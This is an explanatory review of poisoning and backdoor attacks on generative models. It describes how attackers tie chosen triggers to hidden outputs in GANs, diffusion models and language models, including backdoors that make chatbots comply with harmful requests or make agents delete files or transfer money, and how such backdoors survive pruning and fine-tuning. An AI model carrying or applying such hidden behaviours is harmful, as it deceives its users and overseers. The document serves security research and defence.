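# Poisoning attacks on deep generative models and their persistence under pruning and fine-tuning

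## Generative models, and how they are trained, reused and modified

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images, sound or text resembling its training data. Nvidia's StyleGAN, for example, turns a list of 512 random numbers into a portrait of a person who does not exist, and a different list produces a different face. In *The Devil is in the GAN*, Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021) altered a copy of StyleGAN so that one list of numbers, chosen in advance, produces a picture of a stop sign. For other lists, the altered copy still produces faces, and its pixel values differ from the original's by just over 2% on average.

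Security researchers call a hidden second behaviour of this kind a backdoor. The trigger is the input that activates it (here, the chosen list of numbers), and the target is the output the attacker wants (here, a stop sign, standing in for something offensive or illegal). Poisoning is the broader term for tampering with a model's training data or training process so that the finished model misbehaves. Few models stay as their makers released them, because other people shrink them, train them further and pass them on. Much of the research therefore concerns persistence, meaning whether a backdoor survives these changes.

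### Four families of generative model

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, start out random. During training, a program runs the network on examples, computes a number called the loss that measures how far the output is from what the engineers want, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The four families of generative models below differ in their inputs, outputs and losses.

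A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator G turns a latent vector z, the list of random numbers, into a sample G(z) in a single pass. The discriminator D takes a sample and returns the probability that it is real. Training alternates between the two on one shared quantity, where x is a real sample and E stands for an average:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

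Updates to D raise this quantity by pushing scores for real images towards 1 and scores for generated ones towards 0. Updates to G lower it by producing images that D scores as real. Users of the finished model need only G. The averages run over random latent vectors, with each coordinate usually drawn from a normal distribution. Any single vector has probability zero, so ordinary training hardly constrains what G does at one exact point, and an attacker could make G output a stop sign there.

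A variational autoencoder (VAE) produces a similar generator but trains it differently. An encoder maps each training image to a narrow normal distribution over latent vectors, and a decoder rebuilds the image from a vector drawn from that distribution. The loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty for distributions that differ from a standard normal. Because of this penalty, engineers can later discard the encoder, draw a latent vector at random from the standard normal and decode it into a new image. The decoder then works like a GAN's generator, and Rawat and colleagues could attack both in much the same way.

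Diffusion models generate by removing noise in many small steps. To train one, a program takes a real image x₀ and mixes in random noise ε, more of it the higher the step number t:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. The network estimates the noise from x_t and t, and the loss is the squared difference between that estimate and the true ε. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes part of the estimated noise at each step, for a few dozen to a thousand steps.

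A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion uses a prompt to steer this process. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and cross-attention layers inside the denoising network mix those vectors in at every step. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on diffusion models, writes the whole system as w = M(y, ε), where y is the prompt, ε is the noise and w is the output image. An attacker can therefore hide a trigger in the prompt or the noise, and can tamper with the text encoder or the denoiser. Partly for this reason, the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) warns that backdoor defences from older kinds of machine learning do not transfer directly to diffusion models.

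A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token; the software draws one, appends it and repeats. In the first and longest phase of training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Developers then usually train the model further on sample instructions with good answers, and on human judgements of its replies. The model's input is a prompt instead of a latent vector. Anyone who can type into a chatbot can therefore supply a text trigger for a backdoor, whereas reaching the trigger in a face generator takes some control over its random numbers, or at least knowledge of them.

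Some families are downloaded far more than others. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing models. Among the most downloaded models in 2025, text decoders (the design behind chatbots) took 20.8% of downloads, diffusion models 19.5%, and GANs and VAEs together 2.8%. The last figure slightly understates the use of VAEs, because Stable Diffusion denoises images in the compressed space of a VAE. The stop sign comes from a family that few people now download, and results on GANs need separate confirmation in other families.

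### Why people start from someone else's model

Training StyleGAN took more than 41 days on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Rawat and colleagues planted the stop sign in less than one day on the same hardware. They argue that companies without the computing power, the data or the expertise will take a finished generator from a third party, which may be malicious. Forty-one days on one processor would not deter many companies today, so StyleGAN itself is no longer a very good example. The argument has more force for current models: StyleGAN has 26.2 million weights, while the average model downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 had 20.8 billion, by Longpre and colleagues' estimate. (The median was much lower, at 406 million.)

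Hugging Face's *Models* page lists 3,192,960 models. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, cites a Hugging Face report that found 1.5% of model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Users can sort the listings by downloads or likes, and models near the top are more likely to become the starting point for other work (Wu, Yang and colleagues, *Learning From the Best*, 2026). Download and like counts are not evidence of how a model was trained.

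Developers also modify models that are themselves modified versions of other models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees through 1.86 million models on the site. One tree begins with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 146 descendants over five generations. Developers made some descendants by training a model further and others by quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The image generator FLUX.1-dev had the most direct descendants of any model in the study.

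Derivative models tend to be less well documented than the models they come from. In Laufer and colleagues' data, a parent's model card, the page that documents a model, is about twice as long as its child's, and roughly 30% of derivative models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The original models are not well documented either. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 and about 39% in 2025. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes its full data recipe. Someone who downloads a fifth-generation descendant will often be unable to find out what went into it.

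### Where tampering can enter

Developers collect enormous quantities of text, or images with captions, from the web. An attacker who plants doctored items where developers will collect them can influence a model without access to the training computers. This attacker controls neither the loss nor the rest of the data.

Access to the training run gives an attacker much more control. An insider, or an outside firm hired to train the model, can change the loss function to train the hidden and ordinary behaviours together.

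An attacker can tamper with published weights after training by downloading a sound model, retraining or editing it, and offering the altered version to others. The stop sign was added to StyleGAN this way, using a method that required neither the original training data nor the training code. People also routinely repackage models, so it is hard to treat every altered copy as suspect. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups converting other people's models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

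The smallest point of entry for an attack is an add-on file. Many users of image generators keep one base model and load small add-ons on top of it, each of which adds a style, a character or a new word. A poisoned add-on can introduce a backdoor even when the base model is clean.

Some older model files could run arbitrary code on the computer that opened them. The SafeTensors format prevents this by storing only numbers and their labels. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that the format does not protect against malicious behaviour by the model itself. A backdoor like the stop-sign one is stored in the model's weights, which the file is meant to contain.

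### Pruning, fine-tuning, LoRA and distillation

Engineers use four operations on finished models for reasons unrelated to security. Each may also remove a backdoor, as discussed later.

Engineers prune a network by removing some of its neurons or setting some of its weights to zero, so that it needs less memory and runs faster. They commonly choose the weights closest to zero and the neurons that stay inactive on a batch of sample inputs. They usually then train the network further to recover lost quality. Generators are harder to prune than classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Engineers can check a classifier's accuracy after each cut, but generators, as Rawat and colleagues note, lack an explicit criterion of that sort.

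Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, usually on a smaller dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a general language model on discharge letters, or an artist might fine-tune an image model on a few dozen drawings. The loss function is often the same as in the original training. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but the size of each change depends on the new data.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts all 16.8 million entries. LoRA freezes W and trains a correction B·A, where B has 4,096 rows and, say, 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. B and A together have 65,536 trainable entries, about 0.4% as many, and the layer then computes with W + B·A. The two matrices fit in a small file, which is why LoRA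 is popular for add-ons. Because W does not change, a backdoor already stored in W remains there, and the correction can at most counteract it.

In distillation, engineers train one model, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher, usually to get a smaller or faster model. For an image generator, the loss can be the average squared difference between the two models' outputs on the same random latent vectors; for a language model, it compares their next-token probabilities. What the student learns depends on the inputs the engineers choose, so if the trigger is not among them, the student sees no example of the target. A defender who downloaded a model to avoid training one may lack the resources to train a student from scratch, as Rawat and colleagues acknowledge.

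### How researchers score an attack

An attacker wants two things that need separate measures. The triggered output should match the target (fidelity), and ordinary outputs should stay good (utility).

For utility, most work on images uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The tester runs a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through an image-recognition network called Inception, records its internal features, and summarises each set by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. Then

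FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

with Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better and zero means that the two summaries coincide. The number only makes sense next to a clean model under the same test. Rawat and colleagues' untampered generator of handwritten digits scored 7.68, and their untampered generator of small colour photographs 51.43. After one of their attacks the same two models scored 7.04 and 51.52, so the first looks slightly better with a backdoor than without, a difference probably too small to mean anything. FID also describes thousands of ordinary outputs as a set. A single stop sign behind a single latent vector leaves no mark on it, and a good FID is no evidence that a model is clean.

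Mean squared error suits attacks meant to make the model produce one fixed image. The tester subtracts the target from the triggered output pixel by pixel, squares the differences and averages them. Some papers report the sum instead, which is easy to confuse with the average. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three values per pixel, the sum is 3,072 times as large.

In attacks on text-to-image models, the attacker's target output is more often a kind of content than a fixed picture, such as a cat whenever the user requests a dog. The CLIP score measures how well a picture fits a text. CLIP is a network that turns pictures and sentences into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which papers often multiply by 100. To measure fidelity, a tester can compare a triggered picture with the attacker's text. To measure utility, the tester can compare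 an ordinary picture with its own prompt.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that yield the target. Lin and colleagues measured an ASR of 96.8% for RickRolling, an attack on Stable Diffusion's text encoder, meaning that 96.8% of triggered prompts about dogs produced cats. The table compares RickRolling with two other attacks that have the same dog-to-cat target. EvilEdit rewrites weights in the cross-attention layers, and the version of PaaS shown here uses DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image model a new subject.

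| Attack | ASR, judged by GPT-4o | ASR, judged by an image classifier | CLIP score against the attacker's text | FID on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 96.8% | 95.4% | 23.88 | 19.25 |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 37.1% | 26.68 | 17.67 |
| PaaS (DreamBooth) | 51.3% | 43.3% | 21.72 | 38.25 |

PaaS has the lowest success rate as judged by GPT-4o and by far the worst image quality, so attacks with higher success rates do not always produce worse images. RickRolling almost always produces the cat, but EvilEdit has a higher CLIP score, probably because RickRolling preserved only 5.5% of the prompt details unrelated to the target, while EvilEdit preserved 85.25%. One ASR column uses the multimodal model GPT-4o to determine whether a picture shows a cat, and the other uses a classifier with a fixed list of labels. This difference alone reverses the order of EvilEdit and PaaS, so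 success rates from papers that used different judges are not directly comparable.

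## What counts as a hidden behaviour, and as its removal

The altered StyleGAN produces a stop sign for one list of numbers and faces for the others. Rawat and colleagues, who presented a short version of their work at the European security conference ESORICS in 2022, turn this kind of description into a definition with four probability distributions. P_sample is the distribution from which users draw latent vectors, and P_data is the distribution of outputs they expect, such as photographs of faces. The attacker chooses the other two: P_trigger, over latent vectors, and P_target, over outputs. The attacker then trains a generator G* to meet two aims, where "~" means "follows the distribution":

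- Target fidelity: G*(Z*) ~ P_target for Z* ~ P_trigger
- Attack stealth: G*(Z) ~ P_data for Z ~ P_sample

In the stop-sign attack, P_trigger puts all its probability on one latent vector, and P_target on one picture. "Stealth" here concerns only ordinary outputs, so it means roughly the same as utility. A model could be stealthy in this sense and still look suspicious to someone who examines its weights.

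The definition also covers larger families of triggers and targets. Rawat and colleagues altered a generator of handwritten digits so that it draws items of clothing whenever the first 50 of its 100 latent coordinates are zero. The other 50 coordinates determine which item it draws, so there are infinitely many triggers and targets.

For classifiers and chatbots, the trigger is usually something added to an input. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) defines a trigger for image classifiers as a function π that changes an image x only slightly, with d(π(x), x) ≤ ε₁, and makes the classifier choose the attacker's label with probability at least 1 − ε₂. A phrase added to a prompt works similarly, although a "slight" change is harder to define for text. The same two aims apply, with prompts in place of latent vectors.

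### When both aims can hold

Rawat and colleagues' first proposition gives two necessary conditions. The support of a distribution, written supp(P), is roughly the set of values it can produce. Fidelity requires

|supp(P_trigger)| ≥ |supp(P_target)|

because a generator gives one output per latent vector and so needs at least as many triggers as targets. The other condition applies when supp(P_target) and supp(P_data) do not overlap, as with stop signs and faces. Stealth then requires

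P_sample(supp(P_trigger)) = 0

In words, a user drawing latent vectors in the ordinary way must have zero probability of drawing a trigger. If 1% of ordinary draws were triggers, about 1% of ordinary outputs would be stop signs, and the outputs would no longer follow the distribution of faces. A single vector meets this condition, and so does the whole family of vectors whose first 50 coordinates are exactly zero, although none of them is an impossible draw. (Computers draw from a finite set of numbers, so in practice the probability is minute rather than zero.)

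The second proposition concerns detection. Suppose that every trigger lies in supp(P_sample), that G* produces a target for every trigger, that targets and ordinary outputs are at least some distance ε > 0 apart, and that G* is continuous, meaning that its output does not jump when its input changes very slightly. Then

P_sample(G*(Z) ∉ supp(P_data)) > 0

Rawat and colleagues call the left-hand side the detection probability. It must exceed zero because abnormal outputs "spill over" from a trigger z* to its surroundings. By continuity, all latent vectors within some small distance δ of z* give outputs less than ε away from the target, and none of these outputs can be ordinary. Since z* lies in the support of P_sample, a random draw has a nonzero chance of landing within δ of it.

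Standard neural networks are continuous, and the support of a normal distribution is the whole latent space, so the proposition applies to the stop sign example. It also implies that such a model cannot meet the stealth aim exactly, because a small fraction of ordinary draws gives abnormal outputs. The conditions in the first proposition are therefore necessary but not sufficient, and a real backdoor of this kind meets the definition only approximately. I think this gap matters little, since untampered generators do not reproduce P_data exactly either.

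A model can produce abnormal outputs for many inputs besides the trigger and still have a tiny detection probability, which is the chance that a random sample is abnormal. In an example from Rawat and colleagues, the d latent coordinates are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, every coordinate of the trigger is positive, and the model produces abnormal outputs for all vectors whose coordinates are all positive. Each coordinate is positive with probability 1/2, so the detection probability is 2^−d. A million samples would contain almost a thousand abnormal pictures with 10 coordinates, but only about one with 20. With 128 coordinates, a common size, the probability is about 3 × 10^−39, and a million samples will almost certainly contain no abnormal pictures.

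The example is hypothetical, and the spill in a real model may have a quite different shape. Even so, a million normal-looking samples show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about three ordinary draws in a million are abnormal. They cannot rule out a trigger that ordinary draws almost never reach.

### Similar phenomena

Some poisoning only makes a model worse. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this availability poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In an early case, researchers showed that spam emails filled with words from legitimate mail could teach a spam filter to block legitimate mail. Such an attack does not meet the stealth aim, and standard performance measures usually reveal it.

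NIST also distinguishes backdoors from targeted poisoning, which changes a model's behaviour on a few chosen inputs. For image generators the difference can be small. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack, Nightshade, which can make a model draw cats when a user asks for a dog. Users will soon notice, since "dog" is an ordinary request. The dog-to-cat backdoors that Lin and colleagues compared make the same substitution, but only when the prompt contains a trigger. Jang and colleagues' own attack has no trigger. Image quality can remain good, but the poisoned model adds a logo to pictures for ordinary prompts, so the attack is not a backdoor.

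Untampered generators can also produce outputs unlike their training data. In *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019) searched untampered GANs for the latent vectors whose outputs came closest to chosen images from outside the training domain. A GAN trained on small photographs of objects produced recognisable copies of images from five unrelated datasets. Increasing the number of latent coordinates from 100 to 512 made the copies closer, reducing the average squared error from 0.0106 to 0.0037. Nearly all the vectors passed statistical tests for being ordinary random draws. *Adversarial examples for generative models* (2017) describes a related weakness in autoencoders, where a small change to the input image can make the model reconstruct a different one.

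Read literally, Rawat and colleagues' two aims also fit these untampered models. If P_trigger is a vector that Pasquini and colleagues found and P_target is the picture it produces, the untampered GAN meets both aims about as well as a backdoored one. Backdoors and adversarial inputs differ in the order of events. A backdoor attacker chooses a trigger and a target and then changes the model to connect them, while an attacker using adversarial inputs looks for an input that exploits an existing model. Someone who has only the finished model cannot observe this order, so one strange output does not prove tampering. NIST cites a theoretical result with a similar implication, that without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data.

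Memorised training data can also resemble a backdoor. Given the opening words of a passage from its training data, a language model sometimes reproduces the rest verbatim, including people's email addresses and phone numbers. The opening words work like a trigger, but nobody chose the pairing, and the model learned it through ordinary training. The "canaries" used in memorisation research are a borderline case. These are artificial, easily recognised examples that researchers insert into the training data and later try to extract from the model. The researchers choose the output in advance, and the technique is much like data poisoning, but the purpose is to measure a privacy risk.

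A conditional GAN takes a label along with the latent vector and produces, for example, trucks for one label and cats for another. Like a backdoored generator, it produces separate sets of outputs for separate inputs, but its makers advertise this as a feature. Rawat and colleagues note that conditional GANs are not designed for stealth. By the same reasoning, if the supplier of the altered StyleGAN listed the stop-sign vector in the model card, the stop sign would be a feature rather than a hidden behaviour. Whether a behaviour is hidden depends partly on what the supplier tells users, which no test of the model can measure.

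### Hard cases

Rawat and colleagues count the poisoning as an attack even though nobody will draw the stop-sign vector by accident and the attacker may have no way to enter it into a victim's system. They consider attackers who have full control of the latent vector, those who have partial control, and those who know only that the victim uses the model. In the last case, the harm comes from the discovery that the model could produce the target. They expect a compliance officer who learned that a company's generator could produce illegal images to shut it down at once. If the company had used the generator to make training data for other products, it might have to show that the data never included a target image, or scrap the products.

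This prediction about companies is plausible, but the possibility of an offensive output is a poor test for a backdoor. Pasquini and colleagues' results suggest that many GANs without a backdoor would fail it, because a determined person can find latent vectors that produce images far outside the training data. The reputational damage from a real backdoor probably depends on evidence that someone planted the image deliberately.

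Another difficulty is that the target can overlap with normal output. Rawat and colleagues give the examples of a generator of de-biased data that becomes biased against a disadvantaged group when triggered, and a generator of anonymised data that starts to release real personal information. Similarly, a generator of synthetic loan records might normally approve half of the applicants from every group, but only a fifth of those from one group when the trigger is present. Because a single rejection is a normal output, the backdoor exists only in the approval rates, and a tester needs many triggered and untriggered records to detect it. The zero-probability condition and the spill-over proposition do not apply here, because both require the targets to be separate from ordinary outputs.

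Overlap also complicates the attack success rate (ASR). *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes a backdoor that makes a language model comply with harmful requests. Masked diffusion models write text by filling in blanks over several steps instead of adding one token at a time. In LLaDA-8B, the ASR was 89% with the trigger, but the model also complied with 18% of the same requests without it, which the paper attributes to the model's own tendency to comply rather than to the backdoor. The trigger therefore adds about 71 percentage points, and a defence that reduced compliance to 18% would have removed the trigger's effect entirely. In Dream-7B, the figures were 87% and 3%, so 18% compliance after a defence would mean that some of the backdoor's effect remained.

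Some developers install backdoors for useful purposes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, describe them with a trigger T, an activation rule A that detects the trigger, and a function U that gives the desired behaviour:

f_B4G(x) = U(x) if A(T, x) = 1, and f(x) otherwise

Here f is the base model. Li and colleagues tested four uses on language models with 7 to 13 billion weights: refusing harmful requests, switching writing style, unlocking restricted answers, and revealing an ownership mark that identifies the model. The formula would describe a malicious backdoor equally well, and the training objective has the same two parts, one for ordinary examples and one for triggered examples.

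Li and colleagues say that beneficial triggers are typically transparent, and a documented safety mode is no more hidden than a conditional GAN's labels. The triggers for ownership marks, however, are often secret, so that an owner can query a suspected copy and check for the identifying reply. A mark with a secret trigger is a backdoor in the technical sense, whatever its purpose. Persistence is usually seen as a problem, but here the owner wants the behaviour to survive fine-tuning by someone who has copied the model.

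*Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses backdoors to block certain pictures. Textual inversion teaches an image generator a new "pseudo-word" for a subject, such as a particular building, by learning a small vector from a few photographs. The publisher of the pseudo-word can train it so that prompts combining it with certain sensitive words produce an unrelated, preset picture. If "flames" were one of those words, a request for the building in flames would produce the preset picture, but a request for a painting of the building would still work.

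The triggers in this case are ordinary words, which people will enter without knowing they are triggers. If P_sample includes every prompt a user might reasonably write, the method fails the stealth aim. It meets the aim only if the publisher excludes the blocked requests from ordinary use, and a journalist illustrating a story about a real fire might disagree with that choice. The definition therefore depends on which inputs someone decides are ordinary.

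### What removal means

After a defence, the same trigger may have any of several effects. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that use software tools and carry backdoors for harmful actions such as deleting files or transferring money. The defender adds a second backdoor, with a known trigger and action, to try to overwrite the unknown one. Huang and colleagues then enter the original trigger and count how often the model performs the original action and how often it performs the new one.

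| Outcome | Original action | New action |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 5% or less | 15% or less |
| Weakened ("partial") | Over 5%, up to 15% | 15% or less |
| Intact ("persist") | Over 15% | Any rate |
| Redirected ("reroute") | 15% or less | Over 15% |

The cut-offs are conventions, and "intact" is a generous label for a backdoor whose ASR has fallen from 100% to 16%. For a different set of measurements, Huang and colleagues count a backdoor as persisting only if its ASR is at least 50%. A backdoor with an ASR of 30% would be intact under the first rule but weakened under the second, so comparisons between studies need the rates as well as the labels.

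For image generators, what replaces the target also matters. Rawat and colleagues pruned several backdoored digit generators and entered the triggers again. With two of the attacks, the pruned generator produced a distorted version of the target, while with a third it produced an ordinary digit. Target distortion rose in all three cases, but only the ordinary digit is what a clean model would have produced.

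A low attack success rate (ASR) does not prove that a backdoor has been erased. In the simplest case, redirection, the model no longer performs the original action, but the trigger still controls what it does. Huang and colleagues' backdoored models output a fixed phrase when they recognise the trigger, before acting, so recognition can be measured separately from action. Some models still recognised the trigger after learning to refuse the harmful action.

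A backdoor may also respond to inputs other than the trigger used in training. Abad and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. They averaged a network's internal features over clean images and over triggered images, and took the difference as the "backdoor direction". Moving the features of clean images along this direction raised the average probability of the attacker's label from about 7% to nearly 100%. They then applied two published repair methods and searched for new image changes that push the features the same way. On a dataset with ten classes, where random guessing gives 10%, the results were:

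| Repair method | ASR, original trigger | ASR, newly found triggers |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 8–21% | 74–87% |
| NAD | 7–10% | 63–85% |

These figures measure more than the surviving backdoor, because Abad and colleagues optimised the new triggers separately for each image, and such searches can also fool untampered classifiers. They chose changes that follow the backdoor direction to address this, but the natural comparison is the success rate of a similar search on an untampered classifier. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) found that their first method for reactivating backdoors through altered inputs also worked on clean models, so they added a penalty to suppress that effect.

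In their other test, which has a clearer control, Min and colleagues briefly retrained repaired classifiers on a small dataset that included a few triggered images. A model that has lost its backdoor should learn it no faster than a model that never had one. Classifiers repaired with leading pruning and fine-tuning methods recovered ASRs of about 82% and 85% on average, while the ASRs of clean models stayed low. The repairs had apparently suppressed the backdoor but left much of what the models had learned about it in place. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) proposes a "backdoor existence coefficient" to measure such remnants separately from the ASR and also reports finding them in defended models.

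One repair, fine-tuning on images that carry the real trigger but have correct labels, passed Min and colleagues' test. Abad and colleagues tried essentially the same repair and found that alternative triggers often still worked. A model can therefore resist relearning its original trigger and still respond to others, so passing either test alone does not show that the behaviour has been erased. Both studies used classifiers. For a generator, the corresponding questions are how quickly it relearns the target and whether some other latent vector or prompt still produces that target.

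All of these tests rely on information that a real defender usually lacks. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot create triggered inputs, and so cannot measure an ASR. At best, the defender can estimate how often the target appears without the trigger. If the backdoor meets the stealth aim, that rate is close to normal both before and after the defence, whether or not the defence has worked.

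A defender who knows the target but not the trigger can search for a latent vector that produces the target, but the search may fail even when the backdoor is present. For one backdoored digit generator, the closest output that Rawat and colleagues' search found was at a squared distance of 815.51 from the target, compared with 820.64 for a clean generator, although the trigger itself produced outputs within 0.407 on average. A defender who knows neither the target nor the trigger can plant their own backdoor and check whether a treatment removes it, but the unknown backdoor may respond differently. Researchers can report an ASR after a defence because they planted the backdoor themselves, but a company that applies the same defence to a downloaded model has no equivalent number to check.

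## Attacks by someone who controls the training or the weights

An attacker who controls the training can write both aims, target fidelity and attack stealth, directly into the loss function. Rawat and colleagues give the general form as

L_adv(θ*) = L_stealth(θ*) + λ · L_fidelity(θ*)

Here θ* stands for the weights of the altered generator G*, and the positive number λ sets how much fidelity counts relative to stealth. For the fidelity term they use

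L_fidelity(θ*) = E[‖G*(Z*) − ρ(Z*)‖²], with Z* ~ P_trigger

where ρ is a function, chosen by the attacker, that assigns a target to every trigger. With a single trigger and a single target, this is the squared difference between the picture the generator produces for the trigger and the picture the attacker wants. Training lowers the two terms together, just as ordinary training lowers one.

Training the same weights to satisfy all the terms involves a trade-off, but it is mild in a large network. When Rawat and colleagues increased λ, the triggered output moved closer to the target and the ordinary outputs moved further from those of the original model, but attacks were effective across a wide range of values. They attribute this to spare capacity, since their GAN generators had more than 2.3 million weights for images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. They think much smaller models may need a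 more careful balance between the terms.

Most of the attacks below have an objective of this form. The stealth term largely determines what access the attacker needs. Some stealth terms require the original training data, while others require only a copy of the finished model.

Adding stop signs to a GAN's training images would not work well as an attack. The images come without latent vectors, so the attacker can't choose which vector produces a stop sign. If p of the p + n training images are target images such as stop signs, the generator should in theory produce targets for a fraction p/(p + n) of ordinary latent draws. Rawat and colleagues had to make targets at least 10% of the training images to get reasonable target outputs, and at that level ordinary outputs got worse and training became unstable. An attacker who controls the loss can tie the target to one particular latent vector.

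### GANs and autoencoders

Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020), in *BAAAN*, presented the first backdoor attacks on autoencoders and GANs. An autoencoder's loss compares the image it rebuilds with the original. The attacker trains the autoencoder as usual on most batches, but in some batches adds a small coloured square to the images and compares the rebuilt versions with a target instead of the originals. The target can be one fixed picture or can depend on the input, such as its photographic negative. Some companies use autoencoders to detect fraud, because unusual records are expected to rebuild badly, and Salem and colleagues warn that a backdoor could let chosen records through.

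A GAN's generator has no input image to mark, so Salem and colleagues put the trigger in the latent vector, by giving one coordinate an extreme value. They then trained the generator against two discriminators. D compares ordinary outputs with ordinary training images, and D_bd compares triggered outputs with images from the target distribution. The generator tries to maximise

½ · E[log D(G(z))] + ½ · E[log D_bd(G(z_bd))]

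where z is an ordinary latent vector and z_bd is one that carries the trigger. The first half rewards stealth and the second rewards fidelity, with equal weights instead of an adjustable λ.

Unlike the squared difference, a second discriminator requires only a collection of target images, so the attacker does not have to decide which trigger should produce which image. In Salem and colleagues' experiments, the targets were subsets of the ordinary outputs: the digits 0 to 4 from a generator of all ten digits, three kinds of object from a generator of ten, and women from a generator of faces. Only the mix of triggered images would be wrong, as with the biased loan records.

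BAAAN requires the original training data, examples of the target and control of the whole training run. Rawat and colleagues object that training against two discriminators is delicate, takes considerable resources and works only for GANs. The attack also cannot alter a finished model such as StyleGAN. Rawat and colleagues developed three other attacks with different access requirements.

TrAIL, short for "training with adversarial loss", trains a generator from scratch. It adds a fidelity term to the generator's ordinary loss, which serves as the stealth term. The attacker needs the training data, a suitable loss function and enough computing power for a full training run. The method does not require a discriminator, so it also works for variational autoencoders.

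ReD, or "retraining with distillation", starts from a finished generator G and uses

L_stealth(θ*) = E[‖G*(Z) − G(Z)‖²], with Z ~ P_sample

The original generator is the teacher and the altered one is the student. The attacker can draw any number of random latent vectors and run G on them to get the correct outputs, so ReD requires neither the training data nor the original training code. Rawat and colleagues also use this average, which they call the expected distortion, to measure how much the altered model's outputs differ from the original's on ordinary inputs.

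There is a much cruder way to combine two behaviours. An attacker can put two generators in one file, along with a step that chooses between them:

G*(z) = G_target(z) if z is a trigger, and G(z) otherwise

This "computation bypass" achieves both aims perfectly. The spill-over result does not apply because G* is discontinuous at the trigger, and random sampling would never reveal the backdoor. But anyone who inspects the network's structure will find a second generator and a branching step that ordinary generators lack. A buyer who can use the model only through an online interface cannot inspect it, so Rawat and colleagues consider access to the model's internals essential for a defender.

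ReX, or "retraining with expansion", resembles a smooth version of the bypass, built from ordinary network parts. The attacker freezes every original weight, adds new units to several consecutive layers and trains only the new units' weights, with the same loss as in ReD. Within the expanded layers, the original and new units do not feed into each other, so each combined weight matrix has the original matrix W and the new matrix W* as diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere. The last expanded layer adds their outputs together. The new units can therefore learn a correction that is close to zero for ordinary latent vectors and large for the trigger.

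Like ReD, ReX needs only a copy of the finished model. Because ReX freezes the original weights, its ordinary outputs generally stay closer to the original model's than ReD's do. However, its blocks of zeros are unusual, and in the experiments on small images a defender could use them to recognise the attack.

Both methods still require the attacker to specify the target. To make a digit generator draw clothing when triggered, Rawat and colleagues first trained a separate clothing generator and used it as ρ. An attacker who wants a whole family of new pictures therefore needs data about that family or a model that already produces it, even when the attack doesn't require the victim's training data.

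### Piano music and faces

Rawat and colleagues tested ReD and ReX on WaveGAN, which generates about one second of audio as a list of 16,384 numbers. Using a version trained on Bach piano music, they chose ten latent vectors as triggers and a one-second drum sound as the target. Their first attempts had difficulty because WaveGAN passes its output through a long, learned filter that gave poor gradients, which training uses to adjust each weight. The attack succeeded after they worked out what the drum sound should look like before the filter and trained towards that.

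Both methods reproduced the drum sound about equally well, with target distortions of 0.4301 for ReD and 0.4207 for ReX. But ReD changed the piano music far more, with an expected distortion of 3,028.9, compared with 1.4 for ReX. If these are sums over all 16,384 numbers, as Rawat and colleagues' definition implies, the average squared change per number was about 0.18 with ReD and less than 0.0001 with ReX. A change of 0.18 would be large for a waveform running from −1 to 1. However, squared error is a poor guide to what a listener hears, because a small shift in timing can produce a large error. A listening test would have been more informative.

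The attack on StyleGAN used a peculiarity of the model's design. A mapping network turns the latent vector of 512 numbers into a second vector of the same length, and the next layer copies this second vector to 18 points in a synthesis network, which draws the face. The 18 copies are normally identical, but earlier research had found that the synthesis network can draw many pictures other than faces if the copies differ.

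Rawat and colleagues therefore searched for 18 vectors that would make the unaltered synthesis network draw a stop sign. They accepted the best result, although it had visible flaws in the middle of the sign and at the bottom of the background. They then replaced the copying layer with a trainable one that outputs the 18 stop-sign vectors for the trigger and closely imitates the old layer for other inputs. The new layer added 4.7 million weights, about 18% of the model's original size. They call this increase substantial but not enough to arouse immediate suspicion.

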